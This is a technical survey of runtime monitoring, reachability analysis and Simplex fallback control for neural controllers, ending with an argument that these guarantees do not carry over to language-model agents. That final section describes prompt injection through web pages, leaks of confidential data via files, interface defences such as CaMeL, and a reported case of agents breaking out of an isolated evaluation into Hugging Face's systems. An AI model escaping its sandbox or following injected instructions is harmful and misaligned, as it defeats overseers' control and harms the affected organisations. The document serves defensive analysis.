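The monitor checks whether the two vehicles collided between reports. In the model of normal driving, the front vehicle travels at 7.5 m/s or more and the rear one at 9 m/s or less. Given only the first report, a collision within ten seconds is possible, since the front vehicle could be at 115 metres by then and the rear one at 125. The second report rules this out, because no run of the model that fits both reports contains a collision. A collision remains possible in the next ten seconds. At 7.5 m/s and 9 m/s, the vehicles would both be at 153 metres after four seconds, and they could still reach the positions in the third report. The monitor therefore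 raises an alert for this interval, though the alert may be false.

If the bounding model contains the actual run, the absence of an alert proves that the run was safe. But the monitor raises an alert only if some run of the model both fits the reports and breaks the property. If no run of the model fits the reports, the monitor raises no alert, so a refuted assumption looks the same as a safe run. A user can detect this failure with little extra work, because one of Waga and colleagues' algorithms keeps the set of model states that agree with the reports, and the model has failed if this set becomes empty.

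A model's coarseness matters less in runtime monitoring than in offline verification. The envelope's over-approximation error builds up from step to step, but an exact reading of all the variables resets it to zero. Bounding models usually allow some unsafe runs, so they cannot prove safety before a run starts, but combined with the readings they can still prove that a particular run was safe.

No algorithm can solve the problem for every bounding model and log. Waga and colleagues tested two partial methods on models of adaptive cruise control. One uses their own program, HAMoni, and the other uses PHAVerLite, a general reachability tool. The times below are averages over 30 random logs, with a limit of ten minutes per log.

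| State variables | Reports in the log | HAMoni (s) | PHAVerLite (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000 | 21 | 227 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.3 | 560 |
| 6 | 100 | 210 | 87 |
| 10 | 10 | 205 | 268 |
| 15 | 10 | timeout | timeout |

The rows come from three different models, so they do not isolate the effect of the number of variables on running time. Within a single family of models, running time grew roughly exponentially with the number of variables. Waga and colleagues consider the method practical up to about five variables. They generated these logs from the bounding models, so the test measures speed and provides little evidence about false alarms.

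To study false alarms, Waga and colleagues simulated 100 runs of a robot whose velocity had to stay between −1 and 1 in each direction, and kept only one reading every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. At short intervals, false alarms occurred mostly in runs that came close to the limit. They consider an interval of 600 milliseconds reasonable if false alarms are acceptable for runs that come within 0.15 of the limit.

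*Offline and online energy-efficient monitoring of scattered uncertain logs* (Ghosh and André, 2022) allows for errors in the readings and their timestamps. Each reading is a set of possible states with an interval of possible times. The bounding model is a linear system in which some matrix entries are known only within a range.

In a one-variable example of the method, the state is multiplied at each step by an unknown factor between 0.9 and 1.2, and the state must stay at or below 1.5. The log has an exact reading of 1 at step 0 and another reading at step 4.

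1. The monitor computes the possible states at each step in between. At step 3 they range from 0.73 to 1.73, so a violation is possible.
2. It takes the states above 1.5 and computes where they can lead by step 4. The result is the range from 1.35 to 2.07.
3. If the reading at step 4 is 0.9, the state cannot have exceeded 1.5 at step 3, and the monitor reports "safe". If the reading is 1.4, the monitor reports "potentially unsafe".

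The second report is a false alarm if the factor is unknown but constant, as in Ghosh and André's definition. A constant factor that takes the state from 1 to 1.4 in four steps is about 1.09, which puts the state at step 3 at only 1.29. The method does not detect this because it lets the factor change after step 3 and so, like a list of sets, loses a link between steps.

If the reading times are uncertain, the monitor repeats the calculation for every possible pair of times. A "safe" verdict applies only at the time steps themselves, so the state could still cross the limit between them.

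*MoULDyS* (2024) describes the program that implements the method. Ghosh and André tested it on models of an anaesthetic in the body, adaptive cruise control and an aircraft in orbiting flight. For the first two models, each step had a 20 or 40 percent chance of being logged, and the monitor behaved quite differently at the two probabilities. Every run was safe, so any alarm was false. These logs came from the bounding models, so the tests don't show how the method performs when the model doesn't fit the system.

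They also use the sets to take fewer readings. After each reading, the monitor computes the earliest step at which the system could break the limit and waits until then to take the next one. In the example with the unknown factor, after a reading of 1, the value can be at most 1.2 and 1.44 at the next two steps, so the monitor can wait until step 3. If the readings are exact and the model contains the actual run, the monitor misses no violation at any whole step.

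However, the skipped readings are also the ones that could show that the model is wrong. Ghosh and André assume that the model fits and contrast their approach with monitors that check this during the run. The sets in the halving system's tight envelope never reach the limit of 1.2, so the method would take no readings after the start and would miss a state of 1.1 at step 1.

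## Computing and checking envelopes while the system runs

A monitor can compare readings with an envelope that a tool computed in advance, or compute a new one from each reading. The choice affects how much computing power the system needs on board and what an alarm means. There are four main designs, and a real system can combine them.

| Design | Work before the run | Work during the run | Meaning of an alarm | Response |
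|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored sets | compute an envelope or a set of certified states | check whether the state lies in it | the proof does not cover this state | warn, or start a fallback |
| Live recomputation | fit a model of the plant | compute new sets from the latest reading | the system might reach an unsafe state within the horizon | brake or change the plan |
| Simplex switching | verify a fallback controller | check that the fallback could still recover | the next command might make recovery impossible | the fallback takes over |
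| Premise monitors | prove safety under stated premises | estimate how likely each premise is to hold | the proof may not apply to this run | depends on the estimate |

### Stored sets and backward reachability

Checking whether a state lies in a stored box takes two comparisons per state variable. But an envelope's steps are counted from the start of the run, so its set for step 7 gives no information about what follows if the system is in one of those states at step 30. A table of certified states avoids this limitation by listing states from which the controller is safe for the next few steps, no matter when the system reaches them. Each successful lookup therefore renews the guarantee.

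Backward reachability finds such states by starting from a target set and working out which states lead there. With disturbances, it can compute either the must-set, which contains the states that reach the target under every disturbance, or the may-set, which contains those that reach it under at least one. Suppose a disturbance of up to 0.1 acts on the halving system at each step, and the target is the set of states within 0.5 of zero. From 0.8, the next state is between 0.3 and 0.5, so the system must reach the target. From 1.2, the next state is between 0.5 and 0.7, so it may reach the target but usually won't. The must-set is $[-0.8, 0.8]$ and the may-set is $[-1.2, 1.2]$.

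A state is certified to reach a goal only if it is in the goal's must-set, and to avoid a forbidden region only if it is outside the region's may-set. A tool may therefore underestimate a must-set and overestimate a may-set, but not the reverse.

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) outlines a method for nonlinear plants but reports no results. It defines only the must-set, which is the wrong set for forbidden regions because it omits states from which only some disturbances lead there. The full version, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), distinguishes the must-set from the set that includes those states, and tests the method.

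Working backwards is hard because a network has no inverse. A ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative input, so infinitely many states can produce the same command. Akinwande and colleagues enclose the may-set as follows:

1. They start with a large box $D$ that contains all states in which the system is supposed to operate.
2. They express the network, bounds on the plant's equations and the condition that the next state lies in the target as a mixed-integer linear program.
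3. An optimiser finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable that satisfies these constraints. These limits form a smaller box.
4. They repeat the calculation with the smaller box as $D$, because the bounds on the plant are tighter there. They stop after ten rounds, or earlier if the box hardly shrinks any more.

For the must-set, their most successful method takes sample points from such a box and keeps those that lead to the target. It then fits a new box inside the region these points span, and uses forward reachability to try to prove that every state in the new box leads to the target. If the proof fails, it searches again inside the failed box. Sampling is used only to choose candidate boxes, so it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

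Both methods were tested over five steps, with controllers of three sizes for each plant. On an attitude control problem with six state variables, the enclosure of the may-set had less than 1/2,900 of the volume of an earlier tool's enclosure and took less time to compute. Computing the must-set took about an hour and a half. BURNS, the only earlier tool for must-sets of nonlinear systems with neural controllers, found no usable set for this problem or for a simple car model. For TORA, the cart with a rotating weight, BURNS found larger sets, but without the final proof.

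FABRIC computes forward sets for most of the horizon and backward sets for the last few steps. If the last forward set lies inside the must-set of the goal, every run reaches the goal. Every run avoids a forbidden region if all the forward sets avoid the region and the last one also avoids the region's may-sets. The table shows the times with the largest controllers. A single forward analysis checks both requirements, whereas FABRIC needs a separate analysis for each.

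| Problem | Steps forward + backward | Forward only (s) | FABRIC, goal (s) | FABRIC, forbidden region (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Car | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

FABRIC checked both car requirements in about a quarter of the time forward analysis took, presumably because the last few forward steps took by far the longest. For attitude control, FABRIC took twice as long as forward analysis.

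These times rule out computing the sets during a run, but a monitor could use sets computed and stored beforehand. Akinwande and colleagues use the sets only for proofs before the run. If a monitor stored the may-sets of an unsafe region for five steps back, any reading outside all of them would mean that the system will be outside that region at the next five sampling times, provided that the premises hold and the system stays in $D$. A reading inside a may-set could trigger a false alarm, because the stored boxes are larger than the true sets.

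### Recomputing from the latest reading

A live computation starts from the current reading, so it avoids the error that an offline envelope has accumulated since the start. The loose envelope of the halving system grows by half at each step and is about 5 wide by step 4. If the monitor reads 0.9 at step 1 with a sensor error of up to 0.1, the possible states form an interval 0.2 wide, and the same loose analysis gives a width of only 0.675 at step 4.

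The computation must finish while its result is still useful. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* reports that computing 12 sets for 1.2 seconds of a quadrotor's flight took 4.89 seconds. A monitor that started this computation in flight would get the result 3.7 seconds after the end of the horizon. Some newer tools are much faster, but the 2026 competition timed them on a 64-core server, and cars don't carry that kind of hardware.

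A monitor can meet a deadline by computing a coarse enclosure first and refining it until time runs out. Every intermediate result is sound, so the monitor can use whichever one it has at the deadline. *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to a one-tenth-scale model racing car with an onboard Nvidia Jetson TX2 computer.

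For many safety-critical systems, engineers must also prove an upper limit on how long each task can take. Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, therefore control the number of refinements with a single precision setting, which the software can choose to fit the time left before the deadline. The smallest limit they established on an Infineon XMC4500 microprocessor was 32.861 milliseconds. This is shorter than the model car's 50-millisecond control step, but the two projects used different hardware, and the smallest limit presumably belongs to the coarsest setting.

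Musau and colleagues tested four kinds of learned controller, all trained on a track without obstacles. One of them steers by camera images. At each control step, the monitor takes the controller's latest steering command, computes boxes around the car's possible positions over a short horizon (two seconds in one of their examples), and checks whether any box overlaps a wall or a traffic cone. The plant model's four variables are the car's two position coordinates, its speed and its heading. The monitor never analyses the network, so the network's size and type don't matter. The method therefore suits camera controllers, which offline tools can analyse only with a model of the camera.

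However, the calculation assumes that the car keeps the same command for the whole horizon, while the real controller issues a new one after 50 milliseconds. The halving system with the plant $x' = u$ shows the consequence. From state 2, the first command is −1, and holding it for two seconds would bring the state to 0. The controller actually changes the command to −0.5 after one second, so the state after two seconds is 0.5, which a set computed with the held command would exclude. The calculation therefore gives an envelope only for the first control step, and after that it shows where the current command would lead.

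Like an offline proof, the runtime check also assumes that the plant model is correct. Musau and colleagues fitted their model to recorded drives, and models of this type are usually accurate only below about 5 m/s.

### When the fallback has to take over

An alarm is useful only if the system can still avoid the danger. In the Simplex architecture, a verified fallback controller can take over from an unverified one, and a switching rule determines which is in control. The fallback is usually simple, which makes it easier to verify. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) call it the baseline controller in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*. Musau and colleagues compare the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

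A monitor that intervenes only when a computed set touches the unsafe region can act too late. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop. A monitor that predicts two seconds ahead, assuming constant speed, raises the alarm $2v$ metres from the obstacle, which is too close to stop if $v$ is above 20 m/s.

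| Speed (m/s) | Alarm distance (m) | Stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 60 | 90 |

At 30 m/s, the car would hit the obstacle even though the reachability calculation was correct.

A safe rule has to check whether the fallback can recover. Let $R$ be a set of safe states from which the fallback keeps the plant safe for good and never leaves $R$. A barrier function can supply such a set. At time $i\delta$, the network proposes the command $u_i$, and the monitor's next chance to intervene is at $(i+1)\delta$. It may let the network keep control for this step only if

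- $F_i$, which contains all states the plant can pass through during the step, includes no unsafe state;
- $X_{i+1}$, which contains all states in which the plant can end the step, lies entirely in $R$.

The proof is again an induction over control steps. Suppose the current state is in $R$. If both conditions hold, the step is safe and ends in $R$. If either fails, the fallback takes over immediately and can keep the plant safe because the current state is in $R$. So every run that starts in $R$ stays safe, whatever the network does.

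Every state in $X_{i+1}$ must be recoverable, because the monitor can't predict which of them the plant will be in. In the braking example, suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the control step is 0.1 seconds and the network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². By the end of the step, the car has covered 2.0 metres and is travelling at 20.2 m/s, and it needs another 40.8 metres to stop. The monitor may therefore allow the command only if the obstacle is at least 42.8 metres away.

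If the check takes a full control step, the fallback can act only one step later. The monitor then has to cover two steps, and for the second it must allow for every command the network might output. If the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², the required distance grows to 45.7 metres.

A live check can use the network's actual command, while an offline rule that depends only on the current state must assume the worst one. If the network is already braking at 1 m/s² and the check takes no time, 41.6 metres are enough instead of 42.8. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) combines offline analysis with live reachability and proves that the combination keeps the system safe. On an inverted pendulum with limited control input, the usable region was 227 percent larger than with an earlier approach.

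A Simplex system also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. Musau and colleagues wait until the learned controller has behaved safely for 25 control steps (1.25 seconds). The induction doesn't require this wait, but switching too often can make the car's motion unstable.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) continues work on the recoverable region by constructing safe regions at runtime for systems with several candidate controllers.

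### Monitoring the premises separately

An offline proof also remains useful during a run if monitors can check its assumptions. For example, one monitor might track the disturbance and another the error of the position estimate. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) points out that it is difficult to build a single monitor for all of a proof's assumptions, so it splits them into parts that available monitors can check. The best split depends on what the sensors observe, which monitoring methods exist and how fast they run.

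The parts of the assumption must together be sufficient for the proof. An analyst can usually find such an assumption with a grid search, for example by running the verification for many combinations of road friction and sensor error and keeping those for which it succeeds.

Each monitor outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that its premise holds. The monitor is calibrated if its confidence matches how often the premise holds. For example, when a calibrated monitor reports 0.9, the premise holds in 90 percent of cases. The proof guarantees safety if every premise holds, so the probability that all premises hold is a lower bound on the probability that the run is safe.

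Two calibrated monitors that both report 0.9 don't determine this probability:

- If the two premises fail independently, both hold with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- If they always fail together, both hold with probability 0.9.
- If they never fail together, both hold with probability 0.8.

Multiplying the confidences is correct if the pairs of premise and monitor output are independent of one another. This is often doubtful. Heavy rain, for example, both blurs a camera image and lengthens the braking distance. Without independence, one can still subtract all the failure probabilities from 1. For five premises at 0.9 each, this gives 0.5, while the product is 0.59.

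A system can stay safe after an assumption fails, so a low value does not show that it is in danger. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* therefore also requires the assumptions to be relevant to safety, and derives a bound on the chance that the system is safe when they fail. Without such a bound, the monitor may raise many alarms about harmless deviations.

### Statistical envelopes

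Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns recorded errors into an envelope for the next run. It needs neither a plant model with guaranteed error bounds nor an analysis of the network. The procedure is:

1. Choose a predictor, such as a simulation or a trained network, that forecasts the states of a run.
2. Record $n$ runs that played no part in building the predictor. The score of each run is the largest distance between the predicted and actual state at any step.
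3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and $\alpha$ is the acceptable probability of a miss.
4. Draw a band of this size around the prediction for the next run.

For 99 recorded runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 95. The method works because the new run's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all the scores, so it has at least a 95 percent chance of being among the 95 smallest. If $k$ is larger than $n$, there are too few runs for the chosen guarantee. A 95 percent guarantee needs at least 19 runs, and a 99.9 percent guarantee needs at least 999.

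Using one score for the whole run keeps the number of runs required low. With a separate band for each of 50 steps, each band's probability of a miss could be at most 0.1 percent to keep the total within 5 percent, which again takes 999 runs.

The guarantee is an average over all the sets of runs one might have recorded, so an unlucky set can give a band that is too narrow. Suppose the band uses the largest of $n$ scores. It covers less than 99.9 percent of future runs only if all $n$ scores fall below the 99.9th percentile of the score distribution, which has probability $0.999^n$. For 999 runs this probability is 37 percent, so one can be only 63 percent confident that the band covers at least 99.9 percent of future runs. For 99.9 percent confidence, $0.999^n$ must be at most 0.001, which requires at least 6,905 runs.

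NNV3's conformal mode gives this stronger kind of guarantee, with 99.9 percent for both coverage and confidence. Tumlin and colleagues used 9,230 samples for each property. This is exactly the minimum if the second-largest score sets the band, which makes the band less sensitive to a single extreme sample. The condition is then

$$0.999^n + n \cdot 0.001 \cdot 0.999^{n-1} \le 0.001.$$

Here the samples are inputs to a single network instead of runs of a control loop. NNV3 trains a simpler model to imitate the network, measures the imitation error on the samples and enlarges the simpler model's output set accordingly. The result is a star set, so NNV3 can check it in the usual way. On TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images, the method took about two minutes for each of three properties. The running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run, so the method can handle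 networks that are too large for sound analysis.

Tumlin and colleagues state that the set is not an over-approximation and may omit the outputs of some inputs. NNV entered the competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) with this mode among its methods. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so a statistical tool gains points on average if more than 15 in 16 of its answers are correct.

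The calculation requires the recorded runs and the new run to be exchangeable, which means that their joint probability is the same in any order. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. Successive steps of one run generally don't, so a single recording with 10,000 steps can't replace 10,000 runs. A new controller can break exchangeability, and so can the monitor. If the engineers recorded the runs without a fallback and the monitor now switches to one, the new runs follow a different distribution.

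A similar problem arises if one applies a guarantee for a single pass through the network at every step of a control loop. The guarantee holds for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples. After one control step, the states follow a different distribution, so the original samples no longer indicate how often the network's output will fall outside the set.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is weaker than that of a sound envelope, which covers every run that meets its assumptions. If 4 percent of drives take place on ice, a band could fail on every one of them and still have 95 percent coverage, as long as it covers the rest. Misses also add up over time. A monitor that computes a new band 20 times per second makes 72,000 predictions in an hour. At a miss rate of 0.1 percent, an average of 72 of them would be wrong.

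## Why the method does not extend to language-model agents

A language-model agent also runs in a loop. A language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Tokens are words or word fragments. A sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network runs again. When the text contains a tool call, such as a request to open a web page or change a file, a program carries out the call and appends the result. In control terms, the tool calls are the commands, and the files, websites and people they affect are the plant.

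Reachability analysis could bound what a language-model agent does over its next 50 tool calls only if five requirements were met, and agents meet them to different degrees. Better tools and faster computers reduce the obstacles that come from size, but others would remain even with unlimited computing power.

| Demand | Cruise control | Language-model agent | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of small, fixed dimension | six numbers | thousands of tokens, plus files and websites | mostly size |
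| Controller that a tool can enclose tightly | 100 neurons, one command | millions to billions of weights, random output | size and kind |
| Written dynamics | differential equations | exact for some software, none for people | kind |
| Bounded start set | a range for each position and speed | a known prompt, but later inputs can be any text | kind |
| Unsafe set in state variables | gap below a limit | possible for some requirements only | kind |

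Undecidability does not explain why the method fails to extend to language-model agents. An agent that can write and run programs can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in general what it will eventually do. Schilling and Zimmermann proved the same for small ReLU networks in a loop, but tools still verify such loops over a fixed number of steps.

### A state that a few numbers can describe

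With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{1000} = 10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, too many for any computer to check one by one. The number alone doesn't rule out reachability analysis, because an interval can cover infinitely many possible positions of a car with two numbers.

Intervals work for cars because the next state can be calculated from the current one by arithmetic. In the general condition that Xie and Alanwar give, the state is a list of $n$ real numbers, and a finite chain of arithmetic operations and functions of one variable produces the next state. The network inside a language model meets this condition, since it replaces each token with a vector and every later step is a calculation on numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 768 entries. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore becomes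 768,000 variables, whereas the largest plants in the 2026 competition for control loops have twelve.

Boxes also represent tokens poorly. Tokens are isolated points in the embedding space, so a box around the vectors of two words consists almost entirely of points that correspond to no word, and the analysis has to cover those points too. The alternative is to list the possible texts, but a prompt in which ten words each have five variants has about 9.8 million versions.

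Nearby texts can also call for opposite actions, as with "Delete the old backups" and "Don't delete the old backups", which differ by one word. If a set of inputs contains both, the analysis has to branch and follow each action separately. This already happened with VerticalCAS, which has only nine advisories. An agent with 20 tools has about $10^{13}$ possible sequences of ten calls, not counting the different text it can write into each call.

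### Which transformers have tools certified?

Language models are transformers, a type of network built around an operation called attention. For each position in the text, an attention layer computes two vectors, a query and a key. The score of a pair of positions is the sum of the products of one position's query entries and the other's key entries. The softmax function turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into positive weights that add up to 1,

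$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}},$$

and the layer uses these weights to average information from all positions.

Attention is harder to enclose than a ReLU layer because it multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, while a ReLU layer multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights. If a query entry and a key entry both equal $\alpha$, which lies between −1 and 1, their product lies between 0 and 1, but treating them as independent intervals gives −1 to 1. Softmax then magnifies the excess. With two scores that can each be anywhere from −1 to 1, the first weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88. Polynomial enclosures of softmax, such as Xie and Alanwar's, preserve more of the dependence between the scores.

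The yearly competition for tools that verify a network without a plant includes two transformers that classify small colour photographs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists them at 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The networks have two and three layers, and their designers kept them shallow and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. They classify about 60 percent of images correctly. Each tool had 100 seconds per image to prove that the label stays the same if each of the image's 3,072 colour values changes by at most 1/255, one step on the usual scale.

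| Tool | Claims proven, of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v, a successor to NNV | 20 |

ACT's perfect score should be treated with caution because the test's designers removed nearly all images for which a search had found a counterexample. A program that answered "proven" every time would probably have scored 200 too. Ladner and colleagues warn that the test may not expose unsound tools. Elsewhere in the competition, ten of ACT's answers counted as incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The test also leaves out the images that the simplest methods could prove, which makes the other tools look weaker than they are.

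The number of parameters alone doesn't determine whether a proof succeeds. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about VGG16, an image classifier without attention that has 138 million parameters, though some of those claims allow changes to only a few pixels. Another test contains image generators with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, some of them transformers, whose input is only five numbers in narrow ranges. The two best tools decided 20 of its 21 cases, proving eight claims and refuting twelve.

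The certificates cover much less for an actual language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Its method uses polynomial zonotopes, but the zonotope for a single attention score would have $768^2$ (about 590,000) terms if written out in full, so the method computes the bounds directly from the formula for the score. This takes about a second per text sample. The tests cover the attention in the first layer, for small regions around five samples, and then the attention in the second layer. They don't cover the other ten layers or the text that GPT-2 produces.

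These results all cover a single pass through a network. A language model makes 1,000 passes to write 1,000 tokens, and each pass depends on the tokens before it. In the CartPole problem, 500 passes through a small network were already too many for a proof that covers the full set of starting states.

### Every string is reachable

Suppose a tool could enclose a large transformer perfectly. It would still fail to exclude any output, because the sampler is random. The network gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the sampler draws it with probability

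$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ is a setting above zero. An exponential is never zero, so every token has a positive probability at every step. The probability of a whole text is the product of such numbers, so it is positive too. The exact set of reachable outputs therefore contains every string up to the length limit.

The probabilities can be extremely small. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $T = 1$ and scores that differ by at most 30, each token has a probability of at least about $10^{-18}$. A ten-token command that erases a disk then has a probability of at least about $10^{-180}$. Nobody will ever see an event that rare, but a reachable set includes every possible event, however unlikely. If any string is unsafe, the exact reachable set overlaps the unsafe region, and a tighter enclosure cannot remove the overlap.

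Control engineers face this problem with random disturbances. If wind speed follows a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, every state is reachable in principle. Engineers therefore either assume a bound on the wind, as in the set $W$, or compute probabilities.

The argument also depends on exact arithmetic and an unrestricted sampler. Computers round very small probabilities to zero, and many deployed systems sample only from the most probable tokens. Some always pick the most probable token, so each prompt has a single output. A useful guarantee for an agent must therefore bound a probability, rely on restricted sampling or restrict the actions the text can trigger.

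### Bounds on probabilities

*BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that bounds the probability that a model's response to a given prompt has a certain property. It explores the possible outputs and adds up their probabilities. Suppose an agent has to answer whether to delete a file. Its first token is "No" with probability 0.90, "Yes" with probability 0.06 and something else with probability 0.04. The probability that it agrees to the deletion is then between 0.06 and 0.10. Suppose one of the other tokens is "Not", with probability 0.03. If the verifier explores the responses that start with "Not" and all of them are refusals, the upper bound falls to 0.07. The interval is correct at every stage and only gets narrower, so the user can stop at any time.

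The user can also set a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and the verifier resolves every sequence whose probability exceeds it. Because probabilities sum to at most 1, no more than $1/\varepsilon$ sequences of any given length can exceed the tolerance, or a million if $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-6}$. This keeps the work finite, but long sequences rarely exceed the tolerance. If each token has a probability of 0.5 on average, a sequence of 20 tokens falls below $10^{-6}$. Unless the first few tokens determine the result, the verifier leaves most of the probability unresolved.

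A small upper bound on the probability of error per response isn't enough for an agent either. An error with probability $10^{-6}$ per tool call has a 63 percent chance of occurring at least once in a million independent calls. The bound also holds only for the prompt that the verifier analysed. Each tool call changes the prompt, and an attacker who writes a web page that the agent opens can look for wording that makes the error likely.

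Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, restrict the sampler instead. At each step, their method keeps the most probable tokens until they reach a chosen share $\alpha$ of the total probability, up to a maximum of $k$ tokens. The possible texts then form a finite tree. A model checker, a program that examines all runs of a finite model, can compute the probability of a property in this tree. Gross and colleagues found that language models typically choose among only a few tokens, though not always the same ones.

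With three tokens per step, there are 59,049 texts of ten tokens but about $7 \times 10^{23}$ of 50 tokens, so this approach also suits only short outputs. The result is valid for a deployed model that samples in the same restricted way. It is less informative about the unrestricted model, because if the kept tokens have 95 percent of the probability at each step, a ten-token text has only a 60 percent chance of staying inside the tree.

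### Surroundings without equations

Classical verification starts from a model that Manganaris and colleagues describe as listing the system's states, the possible actions, the transitions between states that each action allows, the starting states, and the basic statements that are true in each state. People can write such a model for some parts of an agent's environment. For example, a file system or a database follows exact rules, which are often simpler than those governing a quadrotor.

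No such rules exist for most websites or for the people who read an agent's emails. An analyst can treat their responses as a disturbance, like wind, but then has to specify the set $W$ of possible responses. Wind speed can plausibly be bounded, but the only set certain to contain every text response is the set of all texts. That set includes prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a web page or document for the agent to follow.

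An agent's start set can be simpler than that of the two cars. The operator often knows the whole prompt and the files, and the start set is then a single point. Uncertainty enters later, with every page the agent reads. Recorded runs can't bound what those pages may contain, because an attacker can write something that appears in no recording. For the same reason, the statistical envelopes of conformal prediction lose their guarantee when someone adapts the inputs to the agent.

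The unsafe set is also harder to define for some requirements than for others. A program can check the file system to confirm that "no file outside this folder changes", but no formula determines which texts count as "harmful medical advice". A second network could make that judgement, and the competition for network verification includes a test of this kind, safeNLP. Its networks, with about 4,000 parameters, classify messages to chatbots. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, and the other handles medical queries.

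The test starts with a sentence and generated variants that have the same meaning. A separate language model turns each variant into 30 numbers, the coordinates of a point. A tool then has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box around these points. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both decided all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples in 662.

The proofs hold for points in a box in embedding space, but a new paraphrase with the same meaning can fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also do not cover the language model that produces the embeddings, so even with perfect verification tools, the link between embeddings and meaning would still depend on testing.

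### Verifying the tool interface

The strongest counterargument is that the analysis can leave out the network. A model's text affects the outside world only through tool calls, and ordinary software decides which calls to carry out. An analyst can therefore assume that the agent may make any permitted call at any time, and prove that no sequence of permitted calls does damage. In the generic algorithm for reachable sets, this means replacing the computed command set $U_i$ with the set of all permitted commands. The result is sound because the agent's actual call is always in that set.

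Suppose an agent can read files, write files in one folder and send emails, and it must never email the contents of a confidential file. The interface sets a bit when the agent reads a confidential file, and blocks all emails once the bit is set. We can prove by induction over tool calls that the agent never breaks the rule. At the start, the agent's text contains nothing confidential. Each call either keeps it that way or sets the bit, which blocks all later emails.

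This proof has a gap. The agent could copy the confidential text into an ordinary file, and a new session could read that file and email it. The interface must therefore also mark every file that an agent writes after reading confidential material. An analyst can find such gaps by checking the possible combinations of markings and calls, which are few because the model leaves out the content of the texts.

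*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this type, CaMeL. A language model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any untrusted text. An interpreter then runs the program, and content from emails or websites can fill in values but can't add steps to it. Each value is labeled with its origin and permitted readers, and the interpreter checks these labels before every tool call. CaMeL solved 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, compared with 84 percent for an agent without this protection.

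The bound in such a proof comes entirely from the interface. It would also hold for a program that output random letters, so it isn't evidence that the agent does its job or chooses sensibly among the permitted calls. CaMeL, for example, can't prevent a malicious email from making a summary wrong.

This approach fails for cruise control. If the network may command any acceleration from −3 to 2 m/s², the ego car can keep accelerating while the lead car brakes. If the cars start 79 metres apart, the gap after 5 seconds would be about 48 metres, but the required distance is about 65 metres. A safety proof therefore has to use the fact that the network brakes when it should. Ignoring the controller works only if the interface can block every dangerous sequence of commands and still allow the task. This is easy for an agent that may only read public documents, but hardly possible for one that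 has to run new code on a company's servers, because some of the commands it needs are also the ones that do damage.

The proof also assumes that the agent can act only through the interface. That kind of assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Finite models learned from runs

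Another approach analyzes a simpler model of the agent. An engineer divides all situations into a few abstract states, such as "reading", "editing" and "publishing", and records how often the agent moves from one to another. A model checker can then compute the probability of reaching a bad state, since model checkers can handle models with far more than 50 states.

Let $h$ map each real situation to its abstract state. The abstraction is sound if, whenever the real system can go from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, the model contains a transition from $h(s)$ to $h(s')$. Recorded runs cannot establish soundness. Suppose the agent was in "editing" 1,000 times and never went straight to "publishing". If the visits are independent, the 95 percent confidence bound still allows the probability of that step to be as high as 0.3 percent per visit. At that rate, the chance of it happening at least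 once in 100 further visits would be 26 percent.

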